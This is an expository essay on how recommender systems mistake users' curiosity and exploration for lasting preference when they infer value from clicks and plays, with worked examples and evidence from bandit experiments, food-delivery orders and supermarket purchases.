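# Engagement with new items as a biased signal of preference

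## How clicks, trials and skips become estimates of preference

Recommender systems choose which songs, films, articles or products to show a person. Most of them learn a person's tastes from behaviour, because it is much more plentiful than ratings. Suppose a listener who has played jazz for years plays a single track of fado, the Portuguese song form. A music service that counts the play as a sign of liking will offer more fado. That may be right, but the listener pressed play without knowing what fado sounded like, and partly to find out, so the play is evidence of an expectation and some curiosity as much as of a taste. The service needs to estimate the lasting value of fado to this listener, meaning how much the listener would value it once familiar with it.

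The idea that choices show preferences is older than the software. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice and leaving mental states out of economics altogether. *Preferences* (2006), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the simplest version of what economists call revealed preference, in which a person holds X to be at least as good as Y if they choose X from some set that also contains Y. Most economists kept the mental notion of preference but adopted the method of inferring a ranking from choices. The same entry reports the objection that some choices also depend on beliefs. Choosing between two sweets may require only liking one of them, whereas choosing a course of higher education depends on what one believes the course will lead to. Choosing an untried genre is more like choosing a course, because it depends on what the person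 expects the genre to be like.

Recommender research adopted the same inference. It uses implicit feedback, meaning behaviour such as clicks, plays, skips and purchases, as evidence of preference in place of stated ratings. Breese, Heckerman and Kadie (1998), in *Empirical Analysis of Predictive Algorithms for Collaborative Filtering*, called this implicit voting, and some of their algorithms assumed that every vote in the database was positive. Hu, Koren and Volinsky, in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, noted that such records contain little evidence of what people dislike. Going from one fado track to a page of fado is also standard practice. Jannach, Lerche and Zanker, in *Recommending based on Implicit Feedback*, describe how a service can interpret repeated plays as a preference for the track, its artist or its whole genre. They add that a shopper may later be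 disappointed with a purchase, or may have bought it for a friend.

### From choice frequencies to values

People do not choose the same way every time, so anyone who infers values from choices needs a rule that allows for inconsistency. The usual one is the Boltzmann choice model, which assumes that people choose options with probability proportional to the exponential of their value. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, used it to bring many kinds of human behaviour under one formula. In its simplest form, for an option *c* from a set *C*, with *r* standing for value to the person, it is

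$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

The number β sets how closely choice follows value. When β is zero, the person picks at random, and as β grows without limit, the chance of picking the best option approaches one (*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, 2024). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) identifies this model with the multinomial logit model and, for choices between two options, with the Bradley–Terry model.

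With two options the formula runs backwards very easily. Dividing one probability by the other and taking logarithms gives

$$\ln \frac{P(1)}{P(2)} = \beta\,(r_1 - r_2)$$

Suppose the service offers jazz and fado side by side a hundred times and the listener chooses jazz eighty times. The odds are four to one, and the natural logarithm of four is about 1.39, so jazz is worth 1.39/β more than fado. The choice frequencies alone cannot separate β from the size of the difference, since doubling one and halving the other leaves every probability unchanged. In practice, the modeller fixes β and then calculates the values.

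The listener in the example has played fado only once. To learn from so few choices, Jeon and colleagues use Bayes' rule, which revises a prior belief in proportion to how well each hypothesis predicted the choice. If β is 1, the service might start by giving equal probability to two hypotheses, that fado is worth one unit more than jazz to this listener and that it is worth one unit less. The first hypothesis gave a 73 percent chance that the listener would choose fado over jazz, and the second gave 27 percent, so after one play the service puts 73 percent on the listener preferring fado. A second play would raise that to 88 percent, while choosing jazz over fado instead would bring it back to 50 percent. With β at 3, the first play alone would have raised it to 95 percent.

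This arithmetic ignores why the listener chose fado. The formula makes room for error, but curiosity is not the kind of error it allows for. One standard derivation, which the *Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* sets out, supposes that a person perceives each option's value with a random disturbance, drawn for every option from the same distribution. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) likewise describes β in standard practice as a fixed number for the overall noisiness of human feedback. Such disturbances favour no option in advance, so they average out over many choices. Curiosity favours whatever the person has not tried, so more data from people trying things for the first time will not average it out. Its effect is therefore included in *r*, the only place left for it in the formula. An estimate for a new item then exceeds the item's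 lasting value, and the excess, called novelty inflation here, depends on how much the user stood to learn.

Recommenders apply the two-option formula on a very large scale. In *BPR* (2009), Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues introduced a training method that takes one item the user has interacted with and one the user has not, and adjusts the model to score the first higher. The model computes the probability of that ordering by passing the pair's preference score through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve running from zero to one. When that score is the difference between the two items' values, this is the Boltzmann formula for two options, with β absorbed into the scores. *Debiased Explainable Pairwise Ranking from Implicit Feedback* (2021) states the labelling rule that items with an interaction are positive and all others are negative.

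### Trials, skips and items never seen

That labelling rule gives the same label to events that bear differently on preference. The data in *BPR* are a set of user–item pairs, so one play of a fado track and forty plays of a jazz track are each recorded as a single pair. The fado play was a trial, which is a user's first click on, play of or purchase of a new item. By the fortieth jazz play, the user already knew the track well. "New" here means new to the user. A newly released track is new to everyone on the platform, but most tracks that are new to a given listener came out long ago, and a fado recording from 1970 is as unfamiliar to the jazz listener as one from last week.

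Negative signals are even harder to interpret. A skip means that the user encountered the item and moved on, but Jannach and colleagues warn that the reason may be the circumstances rather than the track. A missing click may mean only that the user never saw the item. Rendle and colleagues describe the unobserved user-item pairs in their data as a mixture of real lack of interest and missing values. This problem particularly affects new items, because users cannot click on an item that the system has never shown them. Estimates of preference can therefore be too high or too low, because a trial can count for too much and a missing click can count against the item. A separate literature covers corrections for exposure propensity, the probability that a given item reached a given user at all.

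In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues used an eye-tracker to measure how often people look at search results they don't click. They gave 34 Cornell undergraduates ten questions to answer with Google and obtained usable eye recordings from 29 of them. Before clicking the third result, participants had looked at the second 82.6 percent of the time. Before clicking the top result, they had looked at the fifth only 8.6 percent of the time. An unclicked link is therefore probably a rejection if it appears above the clicked one, but probably not if it appears well below.

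The same study provided early evidence that clicks are, as Joachims and colleagues concluded, "informative but biased". In a second phase, with 16 usable recordings, the researchers secretly swapped the top two results for some participants and reversed the whole list for others, while separate judges rated the links' relevance. Participants trusted the ranking. On unaltered pages where they clicked just one of the top two links, 19 of 20 clicks went to the first when the judges preferred it, and five of seven still did when the judges preferred the second. The other links on the page also affected clicks, since participants with reversed lists clicked on links that the judges rated less relevant on average.

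Their remedy was to treat a click as a comparison rather than an endorsement, inferring that the user preferred the clicked link to the links above it that they had passed over. These comparisons agreed with the judges 80.8 percent of the time in the first phase, not far below the 89.5 percent agreement between two judges. A longer version of the study, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (2007), explicitly based the method on revealed preference.

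This is good evidence that clicks carry information about preference, but those judges rated the abstracts, the few lines of text on the results page that a user sees before clicking. In the second phase judges also rated the pages behind the links, and agreement fell from 83.1 percent for abstracts to 78.2 percent for pages. The study is too small to establish that difference, but one would expect a gap between how promising something looks and how good it proves. That gap could be much wider for a fado track than for a web page with a bus map.

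### Exploration by the user and by the system

The bandit is a standard statistical model of repeated choice among options whose average rewards are unknown and can be learned only by trying them. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", and *TS-Insight* (2025) retells the original example of a gambler in front of a row of them. Pulling the arm that has paid best so far is called exploitation, and pulling a less certain arm to learn more about it is called exploration. A gambler who never explores may never find the best machine.

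Two rules for balancing exploration and exploitation recur in the literature. An upper-confidence-bound rule adds to each option's estimated reward a bonus that grows with the uncertainty about it, and picks the highest total. Thompson sampling draws one random value for each option from the chooser's current beliefs about it, and picks the highest draw. Thompson sampling has no explicit bonus, as *Ballad* (2026) notes, but the chooser still tries uncertain options because they sometimes produce very high draws. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes Thompson sampling as choosing each option with the probability that it is the best one.

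Neither rule tries things at random. In a three-armed example from *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017), Thompson sampling picks the arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, passing over the arm where more feedback would not help. A listener who chose music this way would sometimes play fado while expecting to enjoy jazz more. That is an exploratory choice, one made at least partly to learn how good an option is. The extra weight fado gets because playing it would be informative is its information bonus.

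Recommender research usually treats the system as a gambler, the user as the slot machine and a click as the reward. *Efficient and Adaptive Posterior Sampling Algorithms for Bandits* (2024) gives online advertising as an example, where showing a user familiar content is exploitation and introducing new and possibly more interesting content is exploration. This approach works well if the reward depends only on how much the user values the item. If the user is also exploring, the reward from a new item includes the user's own information bonus, and the system will overestimate how much the user values the item.

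Some recent work still treats clicks as evidence of preference. *IncVNM* (Wei and Liu, 2026) presents a recommender for products with uncertain outcomes, such as shares and insurance contracts. It learns a curve that assigns a value to every possible outcome, using the order in which a user clicks on products in a displayed list, because "earlier clicks provide stronger evidence of preference". It treats a product clicked earlier as preferred to one clicked later, and the last product clicked as preferred to every unclicked product in the list. If a user clicks three of eight shares, the system obtains seven comparisons: the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over each of the other five. It then changes the curve as little as possible to fit them. The design leaves exploration to the system, which includes some less promising products in its lists to gather more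 information.

Wei and Liu themselves describe people as browsing for product information before they decide to buy, so an early click may go to the product the user knows least about. The evidence on click order from Joachims and colleagues is thin, but it does little to support the rule. When judges rated the actual pages, the later of two clicked links was the better one 64.3 percent of the time, plus or minus 15.4 points, so an even split remains possible. Joachims and colleagues plausibly suggested that a misleadingly promising abstract draws the first click, and the user then comes back and picks something else. Ratings of the abstracts alone were more mixed, favouring later clicks in the first phase and neither order clearly in the second. These searches were also for facts rather than investments, so the results may not carry over.

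*IncVNM* allows for misleading clicks but treats them as response errors, caused by accident or by products too similar to tell apart. The test made the same assumption. A simulated user clicked every displayed share whose expected value to it was above the catalogue median, and the researchers then altered some of the click sequences by swapping two clicks, inserting one or deleting one. Over 580 rounds with 463 American shares, the system ranked its top picks far more accurately than four competing methods, even when half the sequences were liable to be altered. This shows that the method can handle a user's random errors. However, the simulated user knew the value of every share before clicking and never clicked to learn about one. Wei and Liu leave experiments with real users to future work.

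## How exploration distorts the estimated value of a new item

Unlike the simulated user in the *IncVNM* test, a listener who has never heard fado does not know how much they would like a fado track. *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022) models a user in that position, who is offered two items and chooses the one with the higher index. The index adds an exploration term to the user's current estimate of the item's utility. The exploration term is larger for items that are less like anything the user has consumed before.

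A simpler version of this index is enough to derive novelty inflation. Let *m* be the lasting value that the user expects from an item, *s* the standard deviation of the user's belief about that value, and κ (kappa) the weight the user gives to each unit of uncertainty. The index is *m* + κ*s*, where κ*s* is the information bonus. For a thoroughly familiar item, *s* is zero, so the index equals *m*.

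People do not always take the higher index, so the index goes into the Boltzmann choice model in the place of *r*. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) fits models of this form to human choices in bandit tasks, with one coefficient for randomness and another for the uncertainty bonus. Write N for a new item and F for a familiar one. Taking logarithms of the odds, as before, gives

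$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{P(N)}{P(F)} = (m_N - m_F) + \kappa s_N$$

A learner that assumes Boltzmann choice calculates the left-hand side from its log of the user's choices and treats the result as the difference in value. The result is the difference in expected value plus the information bonus, so the learner overestimates what the user expects from the new item by κ*s*. Knowing exactly how noisy the user's choices are would not correct this error, because the learner has already divided out β.

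In an invented example, a familiar jazz track has *m* = 3 and *s* = 0, a new fado track has *m* = 2.5 and *s* = 1, κ is 1 and β is 2. The user expects to like the fado 0.5 less than the jazz. But the fado's index is 3.5 and the jazz's is 3, so the user picks the fado about 73 percent of the time. From that rate, the learner infers that the fado is worth 0.5 more than the jazz, which is the right size of difference with the wrong sign. A service that ranks tracks by these estimates will put the fado first for someone who expects to prefer the jazz.

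A κ of 1 is plausible, at least in the laboratory. In *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, Tomov, Truong and colleagues (2020) had 31 people choose repeatedly between two options that paid out points. They fitted a model of these choices with separate weights for expected reward and uncertainty. The weights were 0.166 and 0.175 respectively, so a unit of uncertainty affected choices about as much as a unit of expected reward. The ratio could be quite different for music.

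The listener in this example can be fully rational. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that most methods for inferring what an agent wants from its behaviour assume optimal behaviour or one of two noisy versions of it, one of which is Boltzmann choice. In one sense, such a method gets the listener right, because playing the fado track was worth 3.5 to them at that moment, counting what they stood to learn. The service then makes the mistake of storing 3.5 as the value of the track itself.

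### Why more data does not remove the error

The bonus shrinks as the user gets to know the item. Suppose the remaining uncertainty after *n* trials is 1/√(1+*n*), which is common when each trial provides the same amount of information. Suppose also that every trial confirms the user's expectation, so *m* stays at 2.5.

| Times the user has tried the fado | *s* | Index | Share choosing fado | Inferred advantage over jazz |
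|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.50 | 73% | +0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 3.00 | 50% | 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 2.83 | 42% | −0.17 |
| Limit | 0.00 | 2.50 | 27% | −0.50 |

Three trials halve the error, but because of the square root, removing nine-tenths of it takes 99. People may well play a song that often, but they rarely watch a film more than a few times, and most products are never tried more often than the early rows of the table show.

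A service that fits one value per item to its whole log mixes these rows together. If the log holds 100 choices by people meeting the fado track for the first time and 100 by people who have tried it eight times, about 115 of the 200 choices go to the fado. The service then estimates an advantage of 0.15 for a track that all of these people expect to like less than the jazz. With 900 experienced choices to 100 first encounters, the estimate favors the jazz, but by 0.10 instead of 0.50. The correct share for the fado is 27 percent, and every earlier stage has a higher share, so any mixture that includes earlier stages is above 27 percent. Ten times as many users in the same proportions would give the same wrong estimate with a smaller margin of error.

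Pooling also distorts comparisons between tracks. If listeners expected the same lasting value from two tracks, a new release that everyone was hearing for the first time would get an estimate of 3.5, while an older track that each listener had tried eight times would get 2.83. The difference of 0.67 comes entirely from how long people have known the tracks.

### Three parts of the gap

So far the comparison has been with what the user expects. The learner wants lasting value, which the user may have misjudged, and the user may also like the newness itself. Write *v* for lasting value and *g* for the novelty pleasure that the user anticipates, and add *g* to the index. The gap then splits into three:

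$$(m + \kappa s + g) - v = (m - v) + \kappa s + g$$

The three terms on the right are the mistaken expectation, the information bonus and the novelty pleasure. If the fado track turns out to be worth 2.3 and its newness adds 0.3, the learner's estimate is 3.8, which is 1.5 too high. The bonus accounts for 1.0 of the error, the pleasure for 0.3 and the mistaken expectation for 0.2.

Existing theory handles mistaken expectations best. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models a user who makes Boltzmann choices from estimates that are wrong at first but improve, so that the average error per choice tends to zero. The model has no exploration bonus, and the paper notes that Boltzmann rationality "is not itself a model of learning or exploration". Experience does not always correct expectations, though. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models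 people who learn their own tastes from what they consume, and finds that this learning may fail when the things they consume always vary together. A listener who hears fado only at a favourite restaurant cannot easily tell how much the music contributed to a good evening. Under some conditions in that model, a pleasant surprise from an underrated good even raises the person's estimate of a good they already overrate.

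The bonus and the pleasure are harder to tell apart, because nearly everything new is also uncertain. In *Novelty and uncertainty differentially drive exploration across development*, Nussenbaum, Martin and colleagues (2023) separated them with a game in which 122 people aged 8 to 27 looked for coins hidden by imaginary creatures. Each round after the first offered two hiding places that players had seen in earlier rounds and one they had never seen. Players knew that each creature had its own favourite places, so at the start of a round all three places were equally uncertain but only one was novel. When two places had nearly equal expected value, adults chose the more novel one 58.3 percent of the time and the more uncertain one 41.9 percent of the time. Adults were therefore drawn to novelty and put off by uncertainty, and a single "curiosity" term would have combined these opposite effects.

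*Novelty is not surprise* draws a similar distinction, using a task in which people searched for a reward through a sequence of choices. Seeking less-visited places explained their behaviour better than seeking uncertain outcomes did, and a novelty-seeker in this sense heads for an unvisited place even when certain which action leads there. Neither study shows that anyone enjoyed the novelty, and in the search task, trying unvisited places is also a sensible way to find the reward. *Striatal Activity Underlies Novelty-Based Choice in Humans* offers closer evidence of pleasure, because the novelty bonus that best fitted people's choices correlated with activity in the ventral striatum, a part of the brain involved in processing reward. Even so, it is safer to treat *g* as a label for whatever attraction newness has beyond information than as a measured feeling.

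The three parts disappear for different reasons. A mistaken expectation disappears when the user finds the item better or worse than they thought. The information bonus disappears when there is nothing left to learn, or when the user has no later choice that the knowledge could inform, as on the last evening of a free trial. Novelty pleasure fades with exposure, even for a user who knew exactly what they were getting.

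### Does choosing the most promising item bring disappointment?

The first part is not always positive, though there is a reason to expect it to be. People try the new items that look best to them, and these include items they have overrated, so trials should disappoint on average. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, proved a similar result for decision analysis. If someone takes value estimates at face value and picks the option with the highest one, that option will on average be worth less than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online explanation of the result, quotes an example with three options that are all truly worth zero and estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages about 0.85, so the average disappointment is also about 0.85. With thirty options,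 it is about 2.

A reader's comment on the same essay gives an example that closely resembles the choice between a familiar item and several new ones. Ten boxes of gold coins are each labeled with an estimate of the number inside. The first label reads 50 and is accurate to within a coin or so. The other nine could be off by as much as 19, and the highest of them reads 60. All nine of those boxes hold 45 coins. Anyone who picks the box marked 60 gets about five fewer coins than they would have from the first box.

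But the curse applies to estimates taken at face value, and the remedy that Smith and Winkler propose is to mix each estimate with a prior one before choosing. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, do this for product experiments at Meta, where the changes that pass a launch threshold tend to look better than they are. In its basic form the calculation is

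$$\text{revised estimate} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau}\,m_0 + \frac{\tau}{\sigma^2+\tau}\,\hat\theta$$

Here θ̂ is the raw estimate, σ² the variance of its error, *m*₀ the average value of items of that kind, and τ the variance of their true values. Suppose that fado tracks are worth 2 to this listener on average, that both variances are 1, and that one track's description suggests a value of 4. The revised estimate is then 3. Tracks with a raw estimate of 4 have an average lasting value of 3, even if the listener chooses them because 3 was the highest revised estimate on the page. A listener whose *m* is already a revised estimate of this kind will find some trials disappointing and others better than expected, but on average they will match *m*.

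Mudd and colleagues prove that, in general, no further correction for selection is needed if the true values and the estimates come from the same joint draw, as when a company tests many product changes and launches the best. A correction is needed when one fixed change goes through several experiments and the company judges it only by the successful ones. The same would apply to a recommender that showed one track under ten cover images and judged the track by the image that attracted the most plays.

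Whether people shrink their first impressions is an empirical question. In one laboratory study, *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration* (Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson, 2017), participants estimating the payouts of slot machines relied more on their starting expectation than they ideally should have. Having to remember the payouts probably contributed. People with a lifetime's experience of blurbs and trailers may or may not discount them by about the right amount.

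Shrinkage does not correct the other two parts of the gap. If every first click includes a bonus of about 1, the average first-click estimate is also too high by about 1, and a service that shrinks its estimates for new items towards that average moves them towards an inflated number.

### When the error is not upward

The derivation does not require κ to be positive. Yao and colleagues let this weight on the exploration term be positive, negative or zero, so their user can be optimistic about unfamiliar items, pessimistic about them, or indifferent to uncertainty. If κ is −1 in the example, the index of the fado track falls to 1.5. The user then picks it less than 5 percent of the time, and the learner infers that it is worth 1.5 less than the jazz, although the user expects it to be worth only 0.5 less.

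There is good evidence that people sometimes choose this way. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts (2012), in *Do not Bet on the Unknown Versus Try to Find Out More*, analysed the choices of 62 people in a six-armed bandit whose arms could switch without warning from winning to losing money. A model that subtracted an uncertainty penalty from each arm's value fitted the choices better than one that added an uncertainty bonus. The best of the new models combined that penalty with a bonus for arms that had probably just changed. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts conclude that both curiosity and caution influence choices, and suggest that earlier experiments found only curiosity because participants could not lose much by exploring. If that is right, κ should be higher for a three-minute track on a flat-rate subscription than for a sofa.

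The same person can also seek uncertainty at some times and avoid it at others. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* reports an experiment in which 194 people turned over cards to learn about four tables, each with two decks, and earned nothing until a test at the end. When choosing between two tables, they mostly explored the one they knew less about. But in about a fifth of choices they knew very little about either table, and then they chose the one they knew better, apparently to save mental effort. A new subscriber who recognizes almost nothing in a catalogue may therefore click on a slightly familiar item, and a month later, knowing the catalogue better, may click on an unfamiliar one.

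Habit and caution produce the same pattern in a log. The bandit models in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* include a separate bonus for repeating previous choices, and a user with a large bonus will pass over new items even without disliking uncertainty. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts considered habit as an explanation for their own result but rejected it because the aversion to uncertainty remained after they accounted for habit.

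Underestimates of this kind last longer than overestimates. With κ at 1, the user in the example tries the fado within the first offer or two, and each trial then reduces the bonus. With κ at −1, it takes about 21 offers on average to produce a single trial, and until then the uncertainty that causes the error does not shrink. A service that responds to the skips by offering less fado will prolong the error further. Yao and colleagues describe how a user turns down the best item because of a poor estimate, and how turning it down keeps the estimate poor. They conclude that this sort of error "cannot be simply modeled as random noise".

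Bad luck can also lead a user who neither seeks nor avoids uncertainty to give up on a better new item. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) considers a person choosing between an option of known value and one of unknown value, helped by a robot that sees the person's choices but not the rewards. The person always asks for the option that has done better so far, and the robot carries out the most frequent request. If the unknown option disappoints early on, the person asks for the known one, and once the robot also picks it in the same round, neither ever switches. Chan and colleagues prove that this can happen with some fixed probability even when the unknown option is better. Treating frequent choices as a sign of what a person likes would have worked if the person had already known both options.

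Exploration by Thompson sampling distorts the estimate in a different way. In *Deconstructing the human algorithms for exploration*, Gershman (2017) showed that the two kinds of exploration have different effects on the curve that relates the probability of choosing an option to its advantage in expected value. An uncertainty bonus shifts the curve sideways. Thompson sampling flattens it, because the values that a person draws for uncertain options vary more, so a given advantage decides the choice less often. Tomov and colleagues found both effects when they varied which options paid a fixed amount and which paid a variable one. The sideways shift was clear, but the flattening was small and only marginally significant when they compared the slopes directly. A model with both kinds of exploration fitted better than one with either alone.

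Sampling flattens the user's choices, which pulls every inferred difference in value towards zero. Suppose the user in the example has no bonus for new items but draws a fresh value for the fado track at each choice, from a normal distribution with mean 2.5 and standard deviation 1, and β is still 2. The user now picks the fado about 35 percent of the time instead of 27, so the learner infers that it is worth 0.30 less than the jazz, when the user expects it to be worth 0.50 less. For a new track with an expected value of 3.5, the learner infers an advantage of 0.30 when the user expects 0.50. The learner therefore overestimates new items that users expect to like less than their usual choice and underestimates those they expect to like more. These errors could average to zero over a whole catalogue and still make the ranking within it worse.

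### What a single log cannot distinguish

A 73 percent share for the fado fits a user who expects 2.5 from it and adds a bonus of 1. It fits equally well a user who expects 3 and adds 0.5, or one who expects 3.5 and adds nothing. All three have the same index and would produce the same log, however long it ran at that level of familiarity. Yet the first user is choosing the fado as an experiment, while the last would go on choosing it. If β is also unknown, an even wider range of users fits the share.

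A falling share doesn't establish that a user had an exploration bonus, even though a bonus should shrink over time. The fall from 73 percent to 50 and then 42 in the table could also come from a user with no bonus who expected 3.5, was disappointed, and lowered the estimate to 3.0 and later to 2.83. The user with the bonus got what they expected and had finished exploring. Fading pleasure in novelty would produce the same curve.

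Zajkowski and colleagues had trouble separating a bonus for information from a high starting expectation, although they had designed their task to avoid this problem. Participants played a series of games with two slot machines. In each game, the experimenters dictated the first four plays, either two on each machine or one on one and three on the other, and then allowed one or six free choices. Information is worth more with six choices to come than with one, so extra interest in the less familiar machine in the longer games indicates a bonus. The model of the choices included both a bonus and a starting expectation for each machine. A higher starting expectation raises the value of the less familiar machine most, as a bonus does, and the fitted values of the two traded off strongly against each other. This made one result, for the games with a single free choice, hard to interpret. The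 trade-off did not affect the change in the bonus between short and long games, because there was no reason for participants' starting expectations to differ between them.

A music service has no equivalent of those dictated plays. Once participants in the experiment could choose freely, value and familiarity became correlated, because they returned to the better-paying machine and so came to know it better. Similarly, by the time a service has a long record of someone's listening, the tracks that person knows best are mostly their favorites, and they have had some reason to avoid most of the tracks they know least. Separating *m* from the bonus therefore requires either choices between items whose familiarity was determined by something other than the user's taste, or an explicit assumption about how the user learns.

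## Evidence that people choose new items partly to learn about them

Most of the evidence for an information bonus so far comes from small laboratory tasks that pay out points. In *Structured, uncertainty-driven exploration in real-world consumer choice*, Schulz, Bhui and colleagues (2019) looked for this bonus in 1,613,967 takeaway orders by 195,333 customers of the food-delivery service Deliveroo, or about eight orders per customer. They counted an order as exploration if the customer had not ordered from that restaurant before. Otto, Devine and colleagues, who later analyzed the same data in *Context-dependent choice and evaluation in real-world consumer behavior*, report that the orders went to 30,552 restaurants in 197 cities during February and March 2018.

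Customers used restaurants' visible features to pick promising ones rather than exploring at random, which suggests that a first order carries information about what the customer expects to like. They also chose restaurants of more uncertain quality more often than expected quality alone would explain, as they would if they added a bonus κ*s* to an expectation *m*. The 2018 preprint, *Exploration in the wild*, states this finding without qualification, while the wording in the journal version is more cautious.

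Uncertainty about a restaurant tends to coincide with other things that could affect orders, so this evidence calls for some caution. Deliveroo now tells restaurants that it shows their rating only after ten rated orders, averages the last 400 ratings, and places well-rated restaurants higher on the list. If single ratings vary by about one star, an average of ten is uncertain by 0.32 stars and an average of 400 by only 0.05. But a restaurant with ten ratings has often just joined the service, and it may be offering an introductory discount. If similar rules applied in 2018, a customer's order could reflect the discount or the restaurant's place on the list as well as curiosity.

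The orders also do not show which restaurants a customer considered and passed over, so Otto and colleagues treated all restaurants of one cuisine in one city as a single choice set. This gave them 821 sets of at least five restaurants. The choice of alternatives matters a great deal, because a restaurant with 40 ratings is an adventurous choice if the others have 400 ratings but a safe one if they have none.

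Schulz and colleagues also found more exploration in cities where restaurants were better on average. A higher average raises what a customer can expect from an untried restaurant, which could explain this finding without an information bonus. But it also raises the value of the customer's regular restaurants, so the net effect depends on how much the restaurants in a city differ. Otto and colleagues offer another explanation. They found that customers were less likely to order from the top-rated restaurant in a set when the set as a whole had higher ratings, and they argue that the value people give an option depends on the options around it. If customers distinguish less sharply among good restaurants, they will spread their orders over more of them, and many of those orders will be first orders, whether or not customers want to learn about the restaurants.

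### What a worse first meal reveals

Exploratory orders turned out worse on average than repeat orders. Much of this gap arises because people don't return to restaurants they disliked, so the gap alone doesn't show that they accepted worse meals to learn about new places. Suppose a customer tries ten restaurants, five worth 4.8 stars and five worth 3.8, and returns only to the better five. First orders average 4.3 stars and repeat orders 4.8, even if the customer correctly expected new restaurants to average 4.3.

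It is more informative to compare a first order with the best restaurant the customer already knows. Before finding a good one, this customer gives up nothing by trying somewhere new. Afterwards, the customer can expect a new restaurant to be half a star worse than the best one they know, so a customer who keeps trying new ones must be getting something else in return, perhaps information or a change from the usual.

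Comparing first orders with what customers expected would measure mistaken expectations, which contribute to novelty inflation separately from the bonus. Star ratings measure this poorly because satisfaction itself depends on expectations. The business school IESE, summarising a study of restaurant reviews, describes how diners expect less of a restaurant with a mediocre score and may then be pleasantly surprised. A five-star rating after a first visit may reflect that surprise, which will be gone by the tenth visit.

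To separate information from variety, it helps to know when the information stops being useful. Feynman's restaurant problem, named after the physicist Richard Feynman, asks how long a diner should go on trying new dishes before settling on the best so far. Suppose that the quality of dishes is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that *n* meals remain, including this one. The diner should be indifferent between settling and trying one more dish when the best so far is worth *x*, where

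$$n x = \frac{1}{2} + (n-1)\,\frac{1+x^2}{2}$$

The left side is the value of eating the known dish at every remaining meal. The right side is the value of trying one new dish, worth 0.50 on average, and then eating whichever dish is better at the other *n* − 1 meals. At the last meal *x* is 0.50, so the diner should try something new only if the best dish so far is below average. With two meals left *x* is 0.59, and with ten left it is 0.76. A diner with ten meals left will pass up a dish worth 0.75 for one expected to be worth 0.50, in order to learn whether the new dish is better and worth eating at the remaining meals.

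*Resolving Feynman's Restaurant Problem* (Christian, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,520 people chose between new and known dishes. How good a known dish had to be for people to choose it over a new one fell linearly with the share of trials remaining. A taste for variety would not predict this, since an untried dish is just as new on the last evening as on the first. The experimenters also controlled the menu, which rules out promotion and changes in availability as explanations. This is good evidence that people value new dishes for the information, and it makes the same explanation more plausible for takeaway orders. However, Deliveroo's customers have no last evening from which to measure how much of their exploring this explains.

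### When the choice comes before the preference

In grocery shopping, by contrast, people became less likely to try an alternative the longer they had stayed with a product. Riefer and colleagues (2017) found this in the purchases of more than 280,000 anonymised supermarket customers over several years. Standard models of choice in a changing environment predict the opposite, because a shopper who has bought one coffee for a year knows less and less about the others, which may have improved, and so should become more inclined to try them.

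Research Live's *When people are willing to try new products* describes two coupon tests whose results agreed. The first used existing records, which covered only redeemed coupons, so the researchers compared how quickly people used them. Customers who had bought the same product many times in a row redeemed coupons for that product faster and coupons for an alternative more slowly. The second test was a new campaign to try to replicate this result. The researchers attribute the pattern to shoppers adjusting their preferences to match what they have been buying.

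*How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* models how people's choices change their preferences. It represents products and preferences as points in the same space, whose dimensions are product attributes. Each choice moves the person's preference towards the chosen product and away from the rejected ones, which makes the same choice more likely next time. In a simulation, strong preferences developed this way without any feedback about how good the products were. In the first accompanying experiment, people came to care more about attributes that had favoured their earlier choice and less about attributes of what they had rejected.

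The experiments matter because the supermarket pattern has a simpler possible cause. Suppose that half of all shoppers switch products on 50 percent of their trips and half on 10 percent, and that nobody's preferences ever change. On the first trip, 30 percent of shoppers switch. Among those who have since bought the same product five times in a row, only 12 percent switch on the next trip, because that group includes very few of the frequent switchers. Riefer and colleagues found large and lasting differences of this kind. People who tried new beers were also more likely to try new detergents, and each person's rate of exploring stayed stable for years. A falling rate of switching therefore does not by itself show that buying a product makes people like it more.

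If choosing does change preferences, lasting value is harder to define, because it may depend on how the user became familiar with the item. Say that a listener would value fado at 2.5 after hearing it for months in a café, but at 3.0 after choosing it for themselves just as often. An estimate of 3.5 from the first few plays is then too high by 1.0 or by 0.5, depending on which history is used to define lasting value. The service also influences which history occurs. If it offers more fado because of an inflated estimate, it may create some of the liking it wrongly inferred, and the jazz that the listener passes over each time may lose some of its appeal.

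Services still need to separate curiosity from taste, because a preference that grows with repeated choice has hardly begun to grow after one play. But such growth is a reason to doubt that the listener had a fixed level of preference for the service to discover. It also means that a later, larger estimate is not always a better measure of the listener's original taste.

Purchase records are weak evidence of motive. Shoppers may stop buying their usual product because a rival was discounted or the usual one had sold out, and they may switch to an old favourite rather than a new item. Coupon data help show when shoppers will respond to a promotion, but someone who uses a coupon for an unfamiliar coffee may want to learn about it, have a change, or save money.

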